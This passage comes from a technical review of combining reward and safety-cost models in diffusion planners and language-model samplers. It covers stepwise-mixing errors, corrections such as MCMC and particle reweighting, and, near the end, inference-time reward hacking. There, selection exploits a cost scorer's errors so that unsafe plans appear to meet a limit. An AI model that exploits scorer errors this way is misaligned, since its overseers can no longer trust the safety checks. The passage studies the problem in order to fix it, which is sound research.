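| Call a locksmith | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Call the dealer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

Combining the models with equal weights over whole texts gives "Take" a total probability of 0.17, because neither of its endings is likely under both models. Combining them step by step gives it 0.5, because the models agree about the first word and their disagreement about the endings affects sampling only after "Take" is written. The sampler then has to choose between two endings, each very unlikely under one of the models. The reply about the wire has a probability of 0.005 under the harmless model, yet it appears a quarter of the time, three times as often as intended.

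The sampler loses the information when it normalises the probabilities. After "Take", the mixed probability of each ending is $\sqrt{0.99\times0.01}\approx0.1$. The two add up to only 0.2, and rescaling them to one removes the evidence that "Take" was a poor start. After "Call", the mixed probabilities already add up to one. Multiplying each first word's probability by the total for its endings, 0.2 for "Take" and 1 for "Call", would give the intended result. Step-by-step mixing is correct only if this total is the same after every possible opening. DeAL's lookahead can recover some of the missing information. GenARM and MOD don't look ahead, and MOD would score "Take" and "Call" equally.

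Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the effect with GPT-2, an early language model, in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave it two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting distributions, hoping to find physicists who were also authors. They generated 200 completions and scored each in two ways, by multiplying the probabilities of the whole completion under the two prompts and by multiplying and normalising at every token. As a check, they compared both scores with the completion's probability after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is".

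The scores for whole completions had a correlation of 0.958 with this check, while the token-by-token scores had a correlation of 0.090, too small to distinguish from zero. Compared with the whole-completion scores, token-by-token mixing favoured "a great guy" and gave too little probability to "Carl Sagan". Many completions of either prompt can begin with "a", so the word scores well under both even though it rarely leads to a physicist who is also an author.

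This small test used an old model, and the researchers chose the 200 completions with a search that used token-by-token scores, so the correlations don't measure how often a sampler would go wrong. The test also involved no reward or safety cost. But a safety system could easily make the same kind of mistake, because the opening words of a harmful answer are often as innocuous as "a".

### Values that assume different futures

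Adding the action values of separately trained policies leads to the same error, because those values are based on different futures, as in the example of the exit and the gold.

Suppose the robot is at a junction. If it turns left, it can either speed through the loading bay, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, or stop at the entrance, for a reward and cost of zero. If it turns right, it gets a reward of 6 at a cost of 2. The reward policy would speed through the bay, so its expected reward for turning left is 10. The cost policy would stop at the entrance, so its expected cost is zero. Subtracting the expected cost from the expected reward gives 10 for left and 4 for right, and the robot turns left. But no choice after the left turn has both a reward of 10 and a cost of zero. Both options there are worth 0 overall, so the robot should have turned right.

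Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a system in which several subagents each learn values for their own reward, and a central arbitrator takes the action with the highest summed value. If the subagents use Q-learning, the combined behaviour is suboptimal, because each subagent's updates assume that it will take its own best action next, while the arbitrator may choose a different one. If they use Sarsa, the combined behaviour becomes optimal, because Sarsa updates each value using the action the arbitrator actually takes next. Each subagent then estimates its own reward under the same policy, so the sum of their values is that policy's value for the total reward.

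*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repairs *Q-learning* in a similar way, by updating each component with the next action that maximises the combined value instead of the component's own value. But both repairs tie the components to one combined policy. If the user changes the weight on cost, the arbitrator chooses different actions, and the old values are for a policy the robot no longer follows. The components then have to learn again, which gives up the main advantage of training them separately.

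Leaving the error in place is sometimes reasonable. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that adding separately learned values has worked well in practice and describes the sum as a rough approximation that takes little compute. But the error matters more for safety. If the values are exact, the sum can overestimate what any single policy can achieve but never underestimate it, because each policy is best at its own objective. The overestimate is largest where the robot can still choose between reward and safety later, so the robot tends to move towards those situations.

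TORA's planners avoid this mistake for finished plans but not during denoising. Each planner's noise prediction is an average over the finished plans that are likely under that planner. When a partly denoised plan could still take either route, the reward planner's prediction therefore mostly reflects the fast route and the cost planner's mostly reflects the slow one.

### When adding scores is exact

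Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, prove that score addition gives exactly the right samples when each model changes a separate part of the output. Their condition has three requirements. Each model may differ from a common background distribution only in its own set of coordinates, those coordinates must be independent of the rest under that model, and the different sets must be independent of each other under the background. With two models, the combination is

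$$P(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_r(x)\,P_c(x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)},$$

where the reference model serves as the background.

Combining the models step by step works when reward depends only on one part of the plan, cost depends only on another, and the two parts are independent. Noise affects each coordinate separately, so the parts stay independent after it is added. The average of $e^{R-C}$ over the endings of a noisy plan is then the average of $e^{R}$ times the average of $e^{-C}$, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. When the parts overlap, the error at these weights is roughly the covariance of $R$ and $C$ among those endings.

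The proof that adding scores is exact covers a weight of 1 on each model and −1 on the background, and it doesn't extend to fractional weights. In the vehicle example, let the reference variance be 100 for both position and speed. The cost model narrows only the position variance, to 0.01, and the reward model narrows only the speed variance, also to 0.01. With weights of 1, 1 and −1, the deterministic sampler gives position a variance of $0.01\times100/100=0.01$, which is correct. With a weight of one half on each model, it gives a variance of 1 instead of 0.02. Separating the objectives removes the error from multiplying different models, but not the error from raising a noised distribution to a fractional power.

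Soiffer and colleagues tested both situations with exact mathematical scores in place of trained networks, so any error had to come from the sampler. They measured how far the samples were from the target distribution. For Gaussians that met the separation condition, the distance was 0.035 with score addition, and a corrected sampler did no better. They then combined two models that each covered four of six clusters and had two in common, so most samples should have fallen in the shared clusters. The distance was 1.21 with score addition and 0.08 with the corrected sampler.

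Bradley and colleagues prove that models that combine exactly still do so after the coordinates are rotated, because the noise is the same in every direction. For example, if a plan consists of two positions along a corridor, their average and the distance between them lie along perpendicular directions. A cost on the average and a reward for the distance could therefore combine exactly if the two quantities were independent in the data. The same reward couldn't combine exactly with a cost on each position, because changing either position also changes the distance.

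If a more complicated invertible transformation separates the objectives, the product is still the right target, but the ordinary sampler may not reach it. Bradley and colleagues show this with images of coloured objects. Yellow objects differ from the grey background mainly in the blue channel of the pixels. Yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones, whose blue channel resembles the background's, but not with brown, grey, green or red ones. More sophisticated samplers also failed on the pairs that failed with the ordinary one.

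The background also makes a large difference. In another experiment, each model generated one object at a fixed location, and the researchers tried to combine up to nine models into a picture with one object at each location. With an empty scene as the background, this worked for several objects and then gradually got worse as more were added, probably because objects cast shadows on each other's areas or block them from view. With a background model that generated one object at a random location, the combination failed completely, and the pictures often contained no objects. That background violates the independence requirement, since an object in one place means every other place is empty.

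### How often do reward and cost separate?

A planner's reference model learns from recorded behaviour. If nearly every recorded trip is either fast or safe, but not both, the model resembles the background that failed. A fast trip is then less likely to be safe, so speed and safety aren't independent even if different coordinates describe them. The SDGD paper observes that recorded robot data often have this pattern.

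Score addition is most accurate when reward and cost depend on separate, independent parts of the plan, but then the robot has little to trade off, because it can choose the best value for each part without giving anything up. A limit on the volume of its warning beeper might be like this, because the beeper doesn't affect the route. A limit on collisions does require a trade-off, because the route determines both the speed of the trip and the danger.

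Partial overlap may still be tolerable. The pictures with several objects came out well despite some shadows, and a planner usually combines only two or three objectives. A developer could estimate the overlap by completing a half-denoised plan many times with the reference model and calculating the covariance of reward and cost among the results. Repeating this for other half-denoised plans would show whether the covariance changes. A constant covariance would be harmless because its gradient is zero, but large differences would mean that the summed score pushes plans in the wrong direction.

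## Which corrections recover the intended distribution?

Most corrections for score addition leave the trained models unchanged and add computation during sampling. Others train one more network to correct the summed score's errors at noisy steps. The guarantees all assume exact models, and with learned models a correction can make the samples worse.

### Extra moves at each noise level

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) makes many small random moves, designed so that a sample's position eventually follows the desired distribution wherever it started. Du and colleagues apply it to combined diffusion models by making several moves at every noise level before going on to the next. The simplest kind of move, called Langevin dynamics, is

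$$x' = x + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla\log p_t(x) + \sigma z,$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ sets the step size and $p_t$ is the product of the noised models. The gradient of $\log p_t$ is simply the summed score. It is the wrong score for the noised target, but it is the right one for $p_t$, and $p_t$ turns into the intended product as the noise disappears. The moves only have to follow this sequence of products, so the sampler never needs the noised target's own score, which is hard to compute.

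In the lane example, the intended variance is 0.02, but the deterministic sampler gives 1. With $\sigma^2=0.01$, each move at the last noise level shrinks the vehicle's distance from the centre by a quarter and adds a little noise. Ten moves reduce the variance to 0.026, and further moves reduce it to 0.023 but no lower, because the steps are too large for Langevin dynamics to be exact. Smaller steps would reduce this error but require more moves.

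The usual remedy is Metropolis–Hastings, a rule for accepting some proposed moves and rejecting others. Suppose the sampler proposes moving the vehicle from the centre to 0.2 on one side. The new position is 0.37 times as likely as the centre under the target, but the reverse move is 2.4 times as likely to be proposed as this one. The sampler multiplies the two numbers and accepts the move with probability 0.88. Otherwise the vehicle stays at the centre for that step.

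The factor of 0.37 compares the probabilities of two positions, so it depends on the difference between their energies. A score gives only the slope of the log-probability at one position. A network trained to predict scores may not correspond to any energy function, since its slopes need not sum to zero around a closed loop. Du and colleagues therefore trained networks to output an energy and differentiated it to get the score, which doubles the memory and computation.

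In one test, each model placed a single object in a picture, and the combination had to put five objects in the right places. The ordinary sampler succeeded 57.4% of the time with score networks and 51.0% with energy networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives each sample momentum so that it travels further per move, raised this to 62.3% for score networks without the acceptance rule and to 72.7% for energy networks with it. Extra computation alone helped much less. In a two-dimensional test, giving the ordinary sampler as many network evaluations as the MCMC methods raised the average log-likelihood of its samples from −6.47 to −2.92, compared with 2.40 for Hamiltonian moves without acceptance. The more elaborate samplers can take five times as long as ordinary diffusion sampling.

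In *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition*, Sjöberg, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) estimate the acceptance step from scores, so existing models need no retraining. A score is the slope of the log-density, so adding up scores along a path between the two positions gives the difference in log-density. For the vehicle, the target's score is 0 at the centre, −5 at a distance of 0.1 and −10 at 0.2. The average score is −5, and multiplying it by the distance of 0.2 gives −1, the logarithm of the density ratio 0.37. For a combination of models, the method does the same with the sum of their scores. With learned scores the result depends somewhat on the path, so the acceptance step is only approximate.

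Estimating the acceptance step lost little accuracy in a two-dimensional test. The ordinary sampler had a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 8.15 and took 0.11 seconds. Hamiltonian moves with the estimated acceptance step reached 4.07 in 1.48 seconds, while the version with a true energy network reached 4.09 in 21.02 seconds. The estimated version was faster than the energy network because it reuses scores already computed while proposing each move.

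The gains were less even on images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the corrected sampler reduced the distance between generated and real images from 31.8 to 13.3, but the share of pictures in the requested class rose only from 74.2% to 75.8%. The sampler made two proposals at each of 1,000 noise levels and accepted about 5% of them, or only about 100 per picture. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the distance fell from 14.5 to 11.6, but the share in the requested class stayed at about 50%.

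MCMC also works poorly when good plans form separate groups. Plans between the warehouse's fast and slow routes run into shelves, so at low noise almost no small move leads from one route to the other. The share of samples on each route therefore has to be set while there is still enough noise to connect them. At that stage, the sampler follows the product of the noised models, which may have the wrong proportions. Enough moves are guaranteed to correct this, but the guarantee doesn't specify how many.

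### Weighted samples that compete

*Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh et al., 2025) keeps the ordinary sampler and runs many samples, called particles, in parallel. Each particle follows the summed score with fresh noise and carries a log-weight $\ell$, which records how far its probability under the sampler differs from that under the target. The method occasionally resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

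For a weighted product with weight $w$ on reward and $1-w$ on cost, the log-weight changes by

$$d\ell = -\tfrac12\,w(1-w)\,\sigma_t^2\,\lVert s_r-s_c\rVert^2\,dt,$$

where $s_r$ and $s_c$ are the two models' scores at the particle's position and $\sigma_t^2\,dt$ is the variance of the noise added in that step. A particle therefore loses weight wherever the models disagree about the direction in which to move it.

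For two half-denoised plans with one coordinate each, equal model weights and a noise variance of 0.4 per step, the formula gives $-0.05\,(s_r-s_c)^2$.

| Step | Plan | Reward model's score | Cost model's score | Weighted sum | Change in log-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | B | 3 | −3 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 2 | −2 | 0 | −0.8 |

After two steps the log-weights are −0.2 for plan A and −2.6 for plan B, so resampling picks A about 11 times as often as B. The ordinary sampler can't detect that B is a poor plan, because the two models' contributions to B's weighted score are equal and opposite. The score is therefore zero in both steps, as it would be if B were good under both models.

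For a plain product, with a weight of 1 on each model, Skreta and colleagues' rules give

$$d\ell = \sigma_t^2\,(s_r\cdot s_c)\,dt$$

plus a constant that is the same for every particle and cancels in resampling. With the scores from step 1, plan A would gain 1.2 and plan B would lose 3.6. Weights outside the range from 0 to 1 reverse the sign of the first formula. If one model has a weight of 2 and the other −1, as in strong guidance, particles gain weight where the models disagree.

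The method's samples approach the intended distribution as the number of particles grows, provided that the scores are exact and the steps are small. Updating the weights takes almost no computation because the sampler already has both scores. Most of the added computation comes from generating many particles. This is no extra work for someone who wants 100 different pictures, but a robot that needs one plan has to generate perhaps 100 and use only one.

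The number of particles required can also grow quickly with the length of a plan. In the lane example, score addition with fresh noise gives a variance of about 0.09 instead of 0.02. Reweighting 100 such samples is, at best, equivalent to drawing about 62 samples from the intended distribution. If ten independent coordinates all had this error, the equivalent number would fall to about one. Chan and colleagues cite a general result that the number of samples reweighting needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the sampler's distribution. Resampling during sampling helps by removing poor particles early, but it can only copy plans that at least one particle has found.

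Skreta and colleagues report that their correction improved text-to-image generation and the design of molecules with several required properties, but neither task tests whether samples stay under a cost limit.

### Learning the exact signal

A guided planner needs no correction afterwards if its predictor gives the right signal for noisy plans. With $\beta=1$, a cost $C$ multiplies a noisy plan's probability by the average of $e^{-C}$ over its possible endings, so the exact penalty is

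$$C_t(x_t) = -\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-C(x_0)}\mid x_t\big].$$

Suppose a noisy plan A is certain to end with a cost of 1, and a noisy plan B is equally likely to end with a cost of 0 or 4. The exact penalties are 1 for A and 0.68 for B, so B is the better plan to continue. A predictor trained by ordinary regression learns the average costs, 1 and 2, which favor A. Another common shortcut averages the possible endings and computes the cost of the result. As with the two ways round the pillar, that average plan can have a collision that occurs in neither ending.

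Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a network $f$ to learn the exact penalty. (They also compare it with the average cost, but print the inequality the wrong way round: the exact penalty is never the larger of the two.) They take $K$ finished plans, compute their costs, add noise to each one and minimise

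$$-\sum_{i=1}^K \frac{e^{-C_i}}{\sum_j e^{-C_j}}\,\log\frac{e^{-f_i}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j}}.$$

The first fraction is a label giving each finished plan's share of the group's total probability. The second is the network's prediction of that share from the noisy versions. Because many finished plans can produce the same noisy plan, the network has to fit an average of exponentials, and it outputs the negative logarithm of that average.

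Lu and colleagues prove that using the labels $e^{-C_i}$, without the denominator, gives the exact gradient for any $K$ above 1, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. They use the fractions because training is more stable, and they acknowledge that this introduces a bias, which shrinks as $K$ grows but can be large for small groups. If training compared A and B only in pairs, the average labels would still favour A, at 0.61 to 0.39, although the exact shares are 0.42 for A and 0.58 for B.

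The tests used offline reinforcement learning, with a learned value as the reward. The method averaged 86.6 on nine datasets of running robots, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser, which uses a regression-trained predictor. Not all of the gap comes from the better signal, because Diffuser plans whole trajectories while this method picks single actions. Another method that generates actions by diffusion scored 86.3 when it chose the best of 50 candidate actions, but 75.6 with a single candidate. On six maze tasks, the new method averaged 78.3 and the next best averaged 74.2. None of the tests included a safety cost.

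The exact signal is correct for only one set of weights, which makes it hard to change them at sampling time. If the user doubles the weight on cost, the exact penalty for plan B rises only from 0.68 to 0.69, because half of its endings still have zero cost. Doubling the network's output would give 1.35. Training one such network for reward and another for cost, then adding their outputs, would generally bring back the error of score addition.

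The guidance network therefore has to be retrained for each weighting, or trained once with the weights as an input, over the whole range that users might request. The second option still keeps some of the benefit of separate models, because the reward model and the cost model for finished plans stay separate and can supply labels for any weighting without new data. But adding a new objective would require retraining the guidance network, and its accuracy at unusual weights would depend on how well the training covered them.

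Barbano, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *CMAD*, go further and drop the explicit target distribution. They argue that nobody knows in advance whether a product of two models is the right combination, so they train extra controls that steer several diffusion models towards a shared objective. This objection is weaker when a KL-penalised trade-off already determines the product. They also have to train the controls for each objective, and have so far tested them only on images of handwritten digits.

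### Correcting action values

Adding separately learned action values has the same flaw, and a similar term repairs it. Let $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ be the values for reward and for negative cost, learned with a KL penalty at $\beta=1$, and let $\pi_r$ and $\pi_c$ be the corresponding policies. The exact value for the weighted objective is $wQ_r+(1-w)Q_c-D$, where

$$D(s,a) = -\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\pi_r(a'\mid s')^{w}\,\pi_c(a'\mid s')^{1-w}\,e^{-D(s',a')}\Big],$$

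Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. If the two policies agree from the next state onwards, the sum is 1 and $D$ is zero. As they disagree more, the sum shrinks and the amount subtracted grows. Hunt and colleagues proposed a term of this kind in 2019 and called it divergence correction.

At the junction from the earlier example, the robot can turn left and then either speed through the loading bay, which brings a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, or stop, which brings neither. Turning right brings a reward of 6 and a cost of 2. With equal weights, no discounting and a reference policy that speeds and stops equally often after a left turn, the weighted values are 4.3 for left and 2 for right. After a left turn, the reward policy would almost certainly speed and the cost policy would almost certainly stop, so $D$ is 4.3. Subtracting $D$ reduces the value of left to 0,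 which is less than the 2 for right, so the robot turns right.

The formula for $D$ contains no rewards or costs, so an engineer could estimate $D$ from the two policies and recorded state transitions. But the formula does contain $w$, so, as with the exact guidance network, a new weighting needs either a new correction or a network that takes the weight as an input.

### Carrying several texts at once

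Chan and colleagues apply sequential Monte Carlo, the general technique behind resampled particles, to mixtures of language models. Their sampler generates several weighted texts in parallel and extends each one by a token drawn from the models' combined, normalised probabilities. It then multiplies each text's weight by the sum of the combined probabilities before normalisation, which ordinary step-by-step mixing discards.

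In the example of the locked car, the total was 0.2 after "Take" and 1 after "Call". Of ten texts, about five would begin with each word. After the next step, each "Take" text has a weight of 0.2 and each "Call" text has a weight of 1, so the "Take" texts hold one sixth of the total weight, which is the intended 0.17. The sampler then measures how unequal the weights are. Here the ten texts are worth about seven equally weighted ones, which is below the researchers' threshold of nine, so the sampler resamples. As the number of texts grows, the result converges to the distribution obtained by mixing whole texts.

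The same algorithm can run on bytes instead of tokens, so the models don't need to share a vocabulary. In practice, though, converting each model's token probabilities into byte probabilities is approximate.

Chan and colleagues tested five tasks: database queries, school mathematics, sorting words, multiple-choice questions and structured JSON documents. They combined either two prompts for one model or two different models, using Llama, Qwen and Phi models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and generated ten texts per run. With two prompts for one model, the combinations generally beat the better prompt alone, except on the multiple-choice questions. Averaging the probabilities can't achieve this, because the expected accuracy of an equal mixture is the average of the two accuracies.

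Of the methods tested, taking the lower of the two models' probabilities for each text did best overall. For safety, this is a stricter form of AND. In the locked-car example, it would give the reply about the wire a probability of 1%, compared with 8% for the equally weighted product. However, it has no weights for adjusting the trade-off.

For products and minimums, runs that came closer to the intended distribution mostly had higher accuracy, so the correction appears to matter in practice. But the models in these tests were all meant to give the same correct answer, so the results don't show how many texts a sampler needs when one model scores a helpful reply higher and the other scores a refusal higher. Ten texts require ten times as many model evaluations as one, although a computer can process them in parallel.

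### A formula that assumes the fault away

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, claim an exact combination of diffusion models without retraining, particles or extra moves. At each denoising step, every single-objective model gives a Gaussian distribution for the slightly cleaner output, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Their sampler draws from the normalised product of these Gaussians, which has

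$$\sigma_w^2=\Big(\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mu_w=\sigma_w^2\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\,\mu_i.$$

If one model has mean 1 and variance 1, and the other has mean 4 and variance 0.5, equal weights give a mean of 3, which is closer to the mean of the model with the smaller variance. When the variances are equal, $\mu_w$ is the weighted average of the means, and the method is ordinary score addition with fresh noise. It would still give a variance of about 0.09 in the lane example.

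The proof is valid for a different objective. Zhang and colleagues reward each denoising step, rather than only the finished output, with the average final reward that would follow if the reference model completed the output. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the objectives combine exactly, without the logarithm of an average of exponentials that caused the earlier problem.

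This changes the sampler's target distribution. If noisy plans A and B are equally likely under the reference model, the original target gives B a 58% share, while the step-level target gives it 27% because it uses the average cost of 2. That extra caution might suit a safety system, but it differs from the trade-off in a KL-penalised model of finished plans.

The theorem also requires every single-objective model to be optimal for the step-level objective. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models with DPOK, an existing method that uses the final reward, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the models they combined. They acknowledge that their sampler is the same as DeRaDiff's, and their contribution is mainly the justification for it.

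The combination still produced good pictures. With equal weights on matching the prompt and on attractiveness, it scored 0.61 and 0.26 respectively, compared with 0.38 and 0.04 for averaging the models' parameters. It took 10.1 seconds per picture instead of 5.1 because it runs two models. The test used 25 prompts and didn't include a model retrained on the weighted reward or a sampler with one of the other corrections, so it doesn't measure how much the remaining error worsens the pictures.

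The table compares the methods, assuming exact reward, cost and reference models.

| Method | Guarantee | Extra computation | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC without acceptance | Right distribution with many very small moves | Several moves per noise level | None |
| MCMC with acceptance | Right distribution with many moves; approximate if estimated from scores | The same moves, plus energy or extra score evaluations | Energy networks, or none if estimated from scores |
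| Feynman–Kac correctors | Right distribution as the number of particles grows | One full run per particle | None |
| Contrastive energy prediction | Right signal with unlimited data and a flexible enough network | One guidance network per step | For each weighting, unless the weights are an input |
| Divergence correction | Right action values if the correction is exact | One correction term per action | For each weighting, unless the weights are an input |
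| Sequential Monte Carlo for text | Right distribution as the number of texts grows | One full run per text | None |
| Step-level alignment | Optimal only for its own step-level objective | None beyond running each model | Single-objective models trained on the step-level objective |

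## What fails when the desired combination is rare in the training data?

A corrected sampler still depends on the models' scores, which are least reliable where training data is sparse. Examples of high reward at low cost may be sparse because, as Chen and colleagues point out, reward and cost often rise together in recorded robot data.

Suppose the reward model's plans have an average speed of 2 metres per second, the cost model's plans average 0.8, and both have a standard deviation of 0.2. Equal weights give a combined distribution centred on 1.4, three standard deviations from each model's average. About one in 740 of the reward model's plans is that slow, and the same fraction of the cost model's plans is that fast. The sampler then relies on both networks in a region where each had little training data.

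Soiffer and colleagues separate the two errors with the triangle inequality:

$$d(\tilde P, P^*)\;\le\; d(\tilde P, P_\theta) + d(P_\theta, P^*).$$

Here $P^*$ is the combination of the true distributions, $P_\theta$ is the combination of the distributions the networks learned, $\tilde P$ is the distribution the sampler produces, and $d$ is a distance between distributions. The first term on the right is the sampler's error, which extra moves or particles can reduce. The second is the models' error, which remains even with a perfect sampler.

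Vitenko and colleagues avoid extrapolating by using only recorded state-action pairs, but a diffusion model returns a score for any input, and the score doesn't show whether it was extrapolated.

### Targets inside and outside the data

Soiffer and colleagues combined a base distribution, which serves as the reference model, with two specialised ones, giving the base a weight of −1 and each specialised distribution a weight of 1. They trained one network to produce all three distributions from 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples, with a label specifying which one to produce. For comparison, they also ran the sampler with exact scores. They corrected the sampler with the Feynman–Kac method, using up to 256 particles.

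In the first test, one specialised Gaussian had a variance of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the other had the reverse. The target was in the middle of the data when the base distribution was wide, but much of it was in the corners when the base was narrow. With a base variance of 1, for example, the target has a variance of 10 along both axes. About 12% of its points lie more than 3 units out along both, compared with 0.1% for either specialised distribution.

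The table gives the distance from the true combination, averaged over 30 runs. The trained network had 10,000 examples.

| Target | Objectives | Trained, 1 particle | Trained, 256 particles | Exact scores, 1 particle | Exact scores, 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the data | Independent | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Inside the data | Overlapping | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Outside the data | Independent | 0.39 | 2.82 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
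| Outside the data | Overlapping | 0.85 | 2.83 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

When the target lay inside the training data, the trained network came close to it with or without the correction. When the target lay outside the data, using more particles made the samples much worse. With overlapping objectives, the error rose from 0.85 to 2.83, which is higher than the 2.29 from always returning the centre of the target. But with exact scores, the same correction cut the error from 0.64 to 0.08. Increasing the training set from 100 to 10,000 examples only reduced the error from 3.61 to 2.83 with 256 particles.

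The researchers repeated the test with mixtures of Gaussian clusters. When the target lay inside the data, the correction cut the trained network's error from 1.17 to 0.14. When they arranged the clusters so that the target lay where all three distributions have low probability, the error fell from 3.96 with one particle to 2.17 with 16, then rose to 2.67 with 256. With exact scores, it kept falling, to 1.47. Some correction therefore helped even outside the data, because the sampler's initial error was so large, but with too many particles the network's errors outweighed the gain.

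The third test used pictures of rooms, and each distribution mixed empty rooms, rooms with a couch, rooms with a second object and rooms with both. The second object was either a framed painting, which rarely competes with a couch for space, or a coffee table, which does. When rooms with both objects were common in the training pictures, score addition usually produced the couch and the painting together but often failed to produce the couch and the table. Using 16 particles fixed the failures with both pairs. When such rooms were rare, the couch and the painting appeared together only occasionally, and the couch and the table never did. Using 16 particles then mostly added distortion.

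These pictures are weaker evidence than the Gaussians. Soiffer and colleagues show examples without counting successes. They also expect nearly all combined pictures to show both objects, which doesn't fit the proportions they describe. In the rare case, the base set had 95% empty rooms, and each specialised set had 95% rooms with its own object alone. In each set, the other three kinds of room made up the remaining 5% in equal shares. Multiplying the two specialised proportions and dividing by the base gives less than 1% for rooms with both objects and about 99% for rooms with just one. If the researchers used these proportions, a correct picture would usually show one object, and only the distortion is evidence of errors in the network.

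### How resampling copies the models' mistakes

For weights of 1, 1 and −1, the Feynman–Kac rule for a particle's log-weight simplifies to

$$d\ell = \sigma_t^2\,(s_r-s_{\text{ref}})\cdot(s_c-s_{\text{ref}})\,dt.$$

A particle gains weight when the reward model and the cost model shift it in the same direction relative to the reference model. If reward and cost concern independent parts of the plan, the two shifts are perpendicular, so their dot product is zero and resampling has no effect.

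Errors in the scores prevent this cancellation. Suppose the true differences are (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the noise variance of the step is 0.4. If the networks' errors turn them into (3, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), their dot product is 2.5 instead of 0, and the log-weight rises by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. For another particle, errors of −0.5 lower the log-weight by 1. Resampling then favours the first particle by a factor of about 7, although neither is better.

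More particles make it more likely that at least one gets a very high false weight, and its copies then crowd out the rest. The sampler in the Gaussian tests resampled at each of 500 steps, so these mistakes had many chances to build up. The errors in the table arose even though the researchers capped the correction at every step. They recommend the cap as a compromise because it limits the damage from bad scores but slows the correction when the scores are good.

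### Separate experts against one shared network

The tests so far used one network for all three distributions. In an appendix, Soiffer and colleagues repeated them with a separate network for each, which is closer to training reward and cost models separately. The separate networks learned their own distributions as accurately as the shared network did. The table again gives errors after training on 10,000 examples.

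| Test | Shared, 1 particle | Separate, 1 particle | Shared, 256 particles | Separate, 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians inside the data, independent | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Gaussians inside the data, overlapping | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Gaussians outside the data, independent | 0.39 | 0.76 | 2.82 | 4.74 |
| Gaussians outside the data, overlapping | 0.85 | 0.89 | 2.83 | 4.42 |
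| Clusters inside the data | 1.17 | 1.20 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Clusters outside the data | 3.96 | 3.85 | 2.67 | 1.36 |

With 256 particles, separate networks did much worse than the shared network on Gaussians outside the training data. With one particle, their error was nearly double the shared network's for independent objectives, but the small difference for overlapping objectives was well within the variation between runs. Separate networks also did worse on the room pictures, where couches often dominated the result and some pictures degenerated completely. On clusters outside the training data, however, separate networks had half the shared network's error with 256 particles.

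Soiffer and colleagues suggest that sharing parameters acts as a form of regularisation. A plausible reason is that a shared network makes similar errors in all three scores. The weights sum to one, so an error common to all three counts only once, while unrelated errors can add up to three times as much.

This weakens the case against joint training in one respect. Training the models separately can make their combination worse, and testing each one on its own objective doesn't reveal how well they will combine. But the shared network was never trained on a weighting or a combined target, so the benefit came from sharing parameters alone. An engineer could share parameters and still set the weights at sampling time, but would have to retrain the network for each new objective. TORA's planners may fall somewhere in between, since they have a common starting point and the separate networks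 here did not.

Joint training on the same records wouldn't supply the missing plans. Joint training has an advantage when the system can generate new outputs during training and have them scored, as in Safe RLHF.

The experiments cover only ordinary diffusion models with one kind of weighting and include no safety task. The researchers conjecture more broadly that no sampling method can efficiently produce such combinations in certain settings. They expect more from changes to training, such as architectures built for combining objects or causes.

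### What strong weights do to learned scorers

When good compromises are rare in the data, raising the weights enough to favor them can amplify the models' errors. If the reference model in the three-route example gives the middle route only 1% and splits the rest equally between the fast and slow routes, weights of 0.5 each on the reward and cost models raise the middle route to just 1.6%. Raising it to 50% takes a weight of about 4.6 on each of those models and −8.2 on the reference model. This would work with exact models, but with learned ones the total error in a log-probability can be 17 times the largest single error.

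A cost scorer has a similar problem, because sampling favors outputs whose cost the scorer underestimates. If its errors are Gaussian with variance $s^2$ and unrelated to the true cost, then at a cost weight of $\lambda$ it underestimates the cost of sampled outputs by $\lambda s^2/\beta$ on average. With $s=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the underestimate is 0.5 at $\lambda=2$ and 2 at $\lambda=8$.

Picking the best of many outputs has the same effect. Suppose 100 candidate plans all have a true cost of 12, the limit is 10, and the cost model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 9.5 on average, so the chosen plan appears to meet the limit. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated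 the item's value. They prove that, for a broad class of selection methods, as selection gets stronger the average true score either moves in only one direction or reverses direction exactly once. In the typical bad case, it rises and then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising.

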